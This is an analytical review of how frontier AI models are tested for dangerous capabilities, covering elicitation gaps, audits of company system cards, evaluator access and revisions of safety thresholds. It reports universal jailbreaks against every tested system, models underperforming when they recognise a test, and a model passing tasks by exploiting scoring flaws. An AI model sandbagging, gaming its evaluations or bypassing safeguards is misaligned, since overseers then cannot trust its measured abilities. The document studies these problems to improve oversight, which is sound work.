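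Claude Code added 36 points to Opus 4.5's score in one comparison and nothing measurable in another. The gain depends on the tasks and on how good the first harness was, so developers can't correct their scores by adding a standard amount. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex. That would catch some badly chosen harnesses, but METR's result suggests it would not have revealed any extra ability in GPT-5.

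XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests to organisations, claims to have got better hacking performance from GPT-5 than its developer, OpenAI, did. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good as its predecessor o3 at hacking exercises and did not reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler of XBOW, 2025) reports that GPT-5 passed 79% of an internal test when run in the company's harness, which has tools designed for language models, a team of specialised agents and a coordinator. The mix of Claude and Gemini models that XBOW had used before passed 55%. In a trial on real systems, GPT-5 broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

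The doubling compares GPT-5 with other models in XBOW's harness. It doesn't measure how much OpenAI's tests understated GPT-5's ability, because XBOW did not run those tests. But GPT-5 and o3 had scored about the same on OpenAI's hacking tests, and XBOW had got little benefit from o3 in the same harness, so the tests probably missed an improvement that mattered in practice. XBOW has a product to sell, and its results do not show that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds.

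Outside testers often have less to work with than developers. AISI writes that it may underestimate what models can do because it often cannot train them further, does not use the largest possible computing budget, and does not always build a special harness. Short testing periods add to this underestimation.

### When a refusal looks like inability

When safety training makes a model refuse a dangerous task in a test, the refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 70 of the 100, regardless of whether it could answer them. It will get about 24 right. The 24% score reflects how the model behaves with its refusals in place, but someone who gets past them could obtain close to 80 correct answers.

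AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. Such a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Safeguards still changed how much work an attacker had to do. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

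A developer therefore needs to test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test estimates what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model's files, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, demonstrated this approach with four older models. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

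| Model | Correct answers to the mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge test alone did not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o complied far more often. The refusal test alone would rate o1 the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew much more and so would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used mild questions instead. They chose their danger thresholds only for illustration.

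*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares versions of the same model with and without safeguards. It estimates usable dangerous ability by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones. In both model families tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the gap between the versions was wider for larger models. If other families follow this pattern, testing only the version with safeguards misses more dangerous ability as models grow. Both families had fairly light safeguards. The estimate may also be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

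Underestimating a model's ability matters most when anyone can download its files, because users can cheaply train the refusals away. OpenAI tried to anticipate this before releasing its open model gpt-oss by training a version of it for harmful tasks. Refusals at least appear in the transcript, so testers can report how many tasks they affected. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that models also sometimes recognise a test or perform below their ability in one.

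### Tests that overstate danger

Tests can overstate ability too. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. A model can also score too high because its training data included the test questions.

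Biology exams are hard to interpret mainly because they test the model, whereas the danger depends on what a person can do with its help. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. AISI also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set of laboratory instructions when they used AI instead of the internet alone. Neither result shows that those people could carry out the instructions.

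Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The participants worked for eight weeks, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

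Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

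These results are far less alarming than the exam scores. In a survey before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. But so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models may therefore have helped novices a good deal, even though the trial did not establish that they helped them finish the work.

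The trial may have understated the models as well. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Practised users might have got more help, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. AISI writes, without giving figures, that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. By the end of 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

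### From known tasks to untested dangers

To measure how far a test understates ability, researchers need a second, better score for the same task. They can get one for hacking exercises and maths problems, which are safe to run and easy to mark. For a danger that nobody has tested, a developer would have to use a correction from another subject, which could be badly wrong. With the same models and software, a larger budget added 12 points in mathematics but almost nothing in medicine.

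Locking a known ability behind a password helps a little in measuring how far tests understate ability, but researchers need to already have an ability to lock and a way to score it. A score that stops rising as the budget grows is also limited evidence, because a better harness or further training might raise it again.

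## Audits of test reports and company responses

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report, often called a system card, with the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations and a conclusion about its risk. Most outsiders have little other evidence about that risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside checks on AI as less rigorous than those on consumer products, company accounts or food. Since 2025, several groups have been checking whether the published results support the companies' conclusions, and whether companies act when outsiders find a danger.

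### OpenAI's biology tests of o3

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 on April 16, 2025. It placed o3 below its High threshold for biology, which a model would cross if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company published scores on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compared those scores with the conclusion. o3 did well on the first test, which OpenAI said was "reaching saturation", meaning it was becoming too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or far outperformed human experts. OpenAI acknowledged that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. It did not explain why o3 still fell short of the threshold, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

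The usual argument for release is that the model failed a test task, but o3 scored at expert level. To rate it "below High", OpenAI had to assume that a model can answer questions as well as an expert and still be of little use to a novice. There are plausible reasons to believe this. A novice might be unable to carry out correct instructions, or the tests might leave out the hardest stages of making a weapon. But OpenAI would have had to say which reason it relied on and give evidence for it. Stein-Perlman thinks the published results seem to suggest that o3 had the dangerous ability, and certainly do not rule it out.

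OpenAI may still have been right. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not establish that AI helped novices finish the work. Evidence of this kind could have filled the gap in the argument, but OpenAI did not have it in April 2025.

One of the four tests also failed to show an improvement. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice. Still, anyone who relied on the published scores would have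 concluded that the new model was no better than the old one at virology.

### The same gap at other companies

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published only six multiple-choice scores, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it might have dangerous biological abilities, and decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities.

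In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high. Google DeepMind didn't either, though Stein-Perlman accepts that its models' scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable.

The post also gives examples of weak elicitation. Meta reported very low scores on some hacking tests, but other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and raised one result from 5% to 100%. The model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its evidence did not support it. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of another research test, Anthropic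 measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had measured the same model at 0.51. Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the difference.

Stein-Perlman calls these elicitation examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The post shows that all three leading developers had published at least one important conclusion without the argument for it, but it has no sample or scoring method, so it can't show how often companies draw unsupported conclusions. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that the tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as remembering a long project. A developer could reasonably make that argument, but would have to include it in the report for others to assess.

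### A checklist for three reports

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti took a more systematic approach by checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, how the developer graded the answers, and how well human experts do. For most tests, two analysts separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before finalising the ratings.

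Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partially met for at least one test, eight of them fully. The totals for individual tests were much lower. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for its test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats.

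None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample question from any test, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had already found that the o3 report lacked such a statement. Without one, a company can describe almost any score as below the threshold.

Missing comparisons can also make a strong result look unremarkable. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, had concluded that a model with roughly expert-level scores was below its threshold.

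The comparison measures the quality of the reporting, and a well-documented test can still be a poor one. It also leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended testing by experts, which may have influenced the companies' decisions more than the benchmarks did. McCaslin helped write the standard, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote their reports. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports available, so most other developers would probably have done worse.

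### Whether the frameworks settle the decision

Even a complete report would not show whether a release was justified unless the developer had said in advance what it would do with each result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks for such commitments in twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasoning for each score with quotations from the framework.

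Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
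| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Analysing risks and setting limits matters most for judging whether a result justifies a release, but it is the area where even the best practice scored lowest. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decision or tell whether it had kept its promises. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so their frameworks did not provide for insiders to check either.

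These percentages describe companies' documents, and a company might do far more than it has promised, or less. The criteria mainly concern whether a commitment exists, and they come from a risk-management framework that SaferAI staff helped to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a young industry might score low against much older ones. The scores date from late 2025, and several companies have since revised their documents.

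### Grades for the 2026 reports

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers newer models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3. It then asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. One area, risk assessment, covers six topics, including dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, trials with human participants and outside testing.

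| Risk-assessment grade | Companies | How the grading guide describes the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C+ | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Partial assessments, uneven validity or elicitation, little external input |
| D+ | Meta | Fragmented assessments, weak validity and elicitation, no external review |
| D− | xAI | The same as for Meta |
| F | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No credible assessment |

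The reports the panel saw were more detailed than those of spring 2025. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's score on a laboratory troubleshooting test with those of twelve people with PhDs. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, so it had to argue only that the model was below Critical. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and applied safeguards anyway. Both companies had stopped relying on low biology scores to justify releasing a model without extra protection.

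Other conclusions depended on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, partly because a senior official thought, from talking with employees and watching their work, that the model could not replace the company's researchers. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations or a controlled trial of whether its chosen flagship model helped people cause harm, though Anthropic had run such trials with Opus 4.6.

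The grades combine how well companies test with how much they publish, so an F could mean that a company did no testing or that it kept the results private. Panel members chose their own weights for the six topics, and not all of them graded every area. The institute published only average grades and had to take the companies' statements on trust. The broad split between the top three and the bottom four is therefore more informative than a difference of one grade.

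Many models have no published results to audit. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies could have run tests without publishing the results.

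### Days to test a model

Most published tests are the developer's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. It also finds that some outside evaluators receive funding from the developers whose models they help test.

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they now got days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Good tests were also getting more expensive. One company that builds evaluations said that a harder hacking test would require it to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

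OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks and at most three. That is longer than the testers described, but both accounts can be true, because the companies reported their longest period and the testers described some of the shortest, and neither gave an average. Even three weeks is short for a test that needs a specially built harness, since AISI staff spent two weeks improving the harness around one model for a single set of cyber tasks.

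Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 ended after the company was already using the model widely internally. Those tests could have influenced the public launch, but came too late to affect the decision to start internal use.

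In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that limits on time, information and model access can make evaluations less rigorous and reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they have struggled to judge safeguards on internal use.

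Companies also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI said that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Once a model is public, testers can test it independently and publish without approval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay some testers and say that payment never depends on the findings. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on their good side".

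In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them privileges like those of employees. That could solve much of the access problem. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published two months later, describes how tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

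### What companies did about adverse findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest count so far of how companies respond to outside evaluations. It covers reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

| Stage of the count | Number |
| --- | --- |
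| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

An adverse finding had to come from empirical work on an identifiable model or developer and point to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers recognise in their own safety frameworks. The researchers set their criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the adverse findings met them.

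A company's response counted as adequate only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. By this standard, 86% of the significant findings had no adequate public response. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had a documented influence on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

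Suppose an outside tester publishes a way to get past a model's biology safeguards. The company retrains its filter within a week, and its next release note mentions "improved robustness" without naming the tester. The danger is gone, but the finding would still count among the 154. The company might have good reasons to stay vague, since details of a repair can help attackers find the original flaw, and its lawyers may not want it to admit the flaw existed. It might also have been working on the problem before the tester reported it, so crediting the tester would be misleading.

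The sample also leaves out unpublished findings. A tester working under a confidentiality agreement may discover a flaw that the developer fixes before launch. OpenAI says some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Those private findings could include many flaws that companies fixed or, equally, warnings that they ignored.

If the researchers classified the findings correctly, companies responded adequately to at least 25 of the 179, or 14%. The true share could be much higher. It would be 57%, for instance, if companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154. The 86% therefore shows how rarely the public can verify a response, but it is a poor estimate of how often companies do nothing. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways others can attribute and verify. They recommend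 formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

### If bad results change little

These audits support the claim that test results can be wrong or that companies can draw too much from them, but they make it harder to argue that clean results speed up development. A clean result can cause a release only if a bad one would have led to a different decision. Suppose a company releases 95 of every 100 models on schedule after clean results and 90 of every 100 after bad ones. Then clean results account for only about five on-time releases for every 100 models with clean results, and the other 90 would have happened anyway.

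Stein-Perlman thinks the companies' reports are poor, but also doubts that they matter much and does not expect test results to have much effect on safeguards, training or release. The Chinese figures support this view. Hundreds of models were released with no published safety result, so public reassurance from a test can't have allowed their release. However, most of those models may have been too weak to raise safety concerns, and private tests could have influenced the decisions to release them.

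The Belfer Center figures are weaker evidence on this point than they first appear. They count only responses to outsiders. A company may pay much more attention to its own tests, which make up most of the evaluations in system cards. The figures also don't measure release dates. Outsiders can publish a finding months after a model's launch, when the company can no longer delay the release and can only repair the model or restrict access to it.

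Anthropic's decisions on Claude 4 suggest that internal test results can affect which safeguards a model gets. The company launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, but gave stronger safeguards only to Opus 4, the model for which it could not rule out dangerous biological abilities. Sonnet 4's more reassuring result meant Anthropic did not have to protect it to the same standard, but did not lead to an earlier release than Opus 4's.

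A clean result could still speed up the few releases that someone has the power to stop. If a safety team, a board member or a government official wants to delay a launch, a reassuring test may remove their best argument. Such cases could be too rare to change the averages much but still include the most dangerous models.

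## The record of thresholds being rewritten

A result "below the threshold" reassures people only if they accept the threshold, and the companies that run the tests also write the thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025 and was reportedly rewriting the replacement in August 2026.

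### Three ways to move a threshold

Suppose the developer in the invented hacking test has promised extra monitoring for any model that can find security flaws in software, which it defines as scoring 12 or higher out of 20. A new model scores 13. The developer could rewrite the threshold to cover only flaws in well-defended systems. It could keep the wording but switch to harder practice programs, on which the model scores 9. Or it could keep both the wording and the test, but respond to a score of 12 or higher with further study instead of monitoring. Each change would let the developer release the model without the extra monitoring, even though the model's ability is the same.

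Outsiders can usually see a change to a threshold's wording or to the response it requires, because both are in the published framework, but a change to the test is easier to miss. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is more demanding than passing a preset test, but it also lets Anthropic replace a test without revising its policy.

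### Anthropic's autonomy threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model could keep itself running, copy itself and gather resources without human help. A model that reached it would need the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic tested for this ability with placeholder tasks meant to represent work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

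In 2024 an outside critic accused Anthropic of treating the threshold as only an early warning, so that a model could cross it without getting the safeguards the policy required. The critic accepted that no model had crossed the threshold and that it might be too low, but wanted Anthropic to raise it officially. The critic later withdrew the accusation, conceding that the policy was ambiguous and had not really promised those safeguards at that threshold.

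Anthropic officially changed the threshold on October 15, 2024. It became a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but no longer triggers the safeguards automatically. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

In a review of its own compliance published alongside the new policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had already replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it considered a better measure, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but judged the resulting risk to be low.

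Anthropic changed the test first and the response afterwards. Nobody has shown that it broke its policy, but the policy was worded too loosely for either the company or its critic to say exactly what it required.

The other two companies also backed away from autonomy thresholds. In AGORA, a database of AI policies, the entry for *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists autonomy among the areas with critical levels. The entry for *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) instead describes levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment, where a model hides unwanted aims. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. All three changes happened within six months. The companies may have independently learned that the threshold was a poor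 one, or each may have found it easier to drop after another had done so.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic had earlier promised to hold back a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, separated the protections Anthropic plans to provide on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

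Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had called its highest standard for protecting model files "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

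In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

The rewrite narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic promises to delay development, but it also requires the company to publish safety goals to measure itself against and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to its thresholds. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

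Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold. If the model had, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company published a report on such risks from Opus 4.6 anyway.

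Version 3.4 no longer includes entry-level automation as a threshold. The AI research threshold is now met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. A separate threshold covers models that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, and it requires an argument that they will not. Anthropic therefore kept much of the required analysis but made the threshold for automated research harder to reach.

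Anthropic clarified the doubling rule twice within five months. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much more demanding. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because it fits two years of growth into one. Doubling researchers' productivity may produce much less progress than that.

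The July 8 revision dealt with a different ambiguity. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it, so progress stays the same overall. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. That argument is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The decision also means that a large contribution from AI doesn't count while something else offsets it.

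METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

Under its first framework, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). In its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no operational role, and allowed the release of models with High abilities if the safeguards were good enough.

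This loosened the rules less than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI had estimated that risk by repeating its ability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. In the earlier example, a model scored 24 with its refusals in place and could have scored 80 without them. The old method would have used the 24, while the new one bases the rating on the 80 and requires OpenAI to assess how well each safeguard works. The new method is stricter about weak safeguards, but the public lost a rating that could show a model getting closer to High.

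OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. But it gave AI self-improvement its own category.

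OpenAI's revised framework is dated April 15, 2025, the day before the company released o3, a model close to its High threshold for biology. OpenAI must have started writing the 21-page document well before then, but it presumably tested o3 while drafting it.

AI Lab Watch pointed out that the 2025 text left the response to Critical abilities unfinished. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way on August 18, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update when the company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The model seems to have reached the threshold before OpenAI finished revising the response.

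### How one company's rule comes to depend on another's

One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards after a rival releases an unprotected model, on the reasoning that an attacker whom OpenAI refuses could use the rival's model instead. The clause changes the response to crossing the threshold but keeps the threshold's wording and test the same. The protection on OpenAI's model therefore depends partly on another company's choices.

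Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, where the clause's conditions don't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's keeps them from becoming the weakest, but still lets OpenAI weaken them a lot. Suppose companies A and B each block 95% of dangerous requests, and company C releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. If A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's and judge that overall risk would hardly change, each could drop to 55%, and C would in effect set the standard for all three. The condition can also raise standards if companies treat it as a continuing duty. If C later blocked 80%, A and B would then have to block more than 80%.

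OpenAI's other main condition is that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and the protection this gives depends on the baseline. Say the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe is 1%, and every developer considers a 10% relative increase too small to matter. The first developer's decision raises the risk to 1.1%, and the second's raises it to 1.21%. After ten such decisions the risk is 2.6%, although no developer has made what it considers a meaningful difference. If they had all measured the combined increase against the original 1%, the second decision would have failed the test.

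Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. The likelihood depends on whether each additional unprotected model helps attackers. If attackers can already get everything they need from the first model, a tenth adds almost no risk, and the marginal-risk argument is sound. But if each new model is more capable, cheaper or easier to obtain, the added risks accumulate.

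In its policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though Anthropic does not necessarily promise to delay. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

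### Were the early thresholds just bad guesses?

Companies defend the changes by saying that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew much about the dangers, and that keeping a bad threshold wastes caution on harmless abilities. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Locking companies into early mistakes could also discourage them from writing precise rules. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

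Some revisions have added caution. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added earlier "tracked" levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April version also raised the security standard for misuse risks. The table compares the main revisions.

| Date and company | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Models near the threshold | Direction |
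| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Autonomy threshold triggers ASL-3 safeguards | It triggers more tests and faster preparation | Abilities at that level do not need ASL-3 | None known to have reached it | Looser |
| October 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for AI research | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI development | Rapid progress could outpace testing | None named | Stricter |
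| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests after three months of improvements | After six months | Short deadlines got in the way of thorough tests | Applied to all models | Looser |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk | High-ability models allowed with sufficient safeguards | Safeguards can cut risk without cutting ability | o3 | Unclear |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Framework covers persuasion | Other policies cover it | Does not fit the definition of severe harm | None named | Looser |
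| April 2025, OpenAI | No stated procedure for a rival's unsafe release | Safeguards may drop afterwards, with conditions | A rival's release limits what safeguards can achieve | None named | Looser |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security exempts only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It exempts all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and other threats matter more | Claude Opus 4 | Looser |
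| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Earlier definitions of critical levels | Sharper definitions | Reserve the strictest rules for the gravest threats | None named | Unclear |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Company plans, industry recommendations and Risk Reports | Ambiguous thresholds, and safeguards too hard for one company | Claude Opus 4.6 | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
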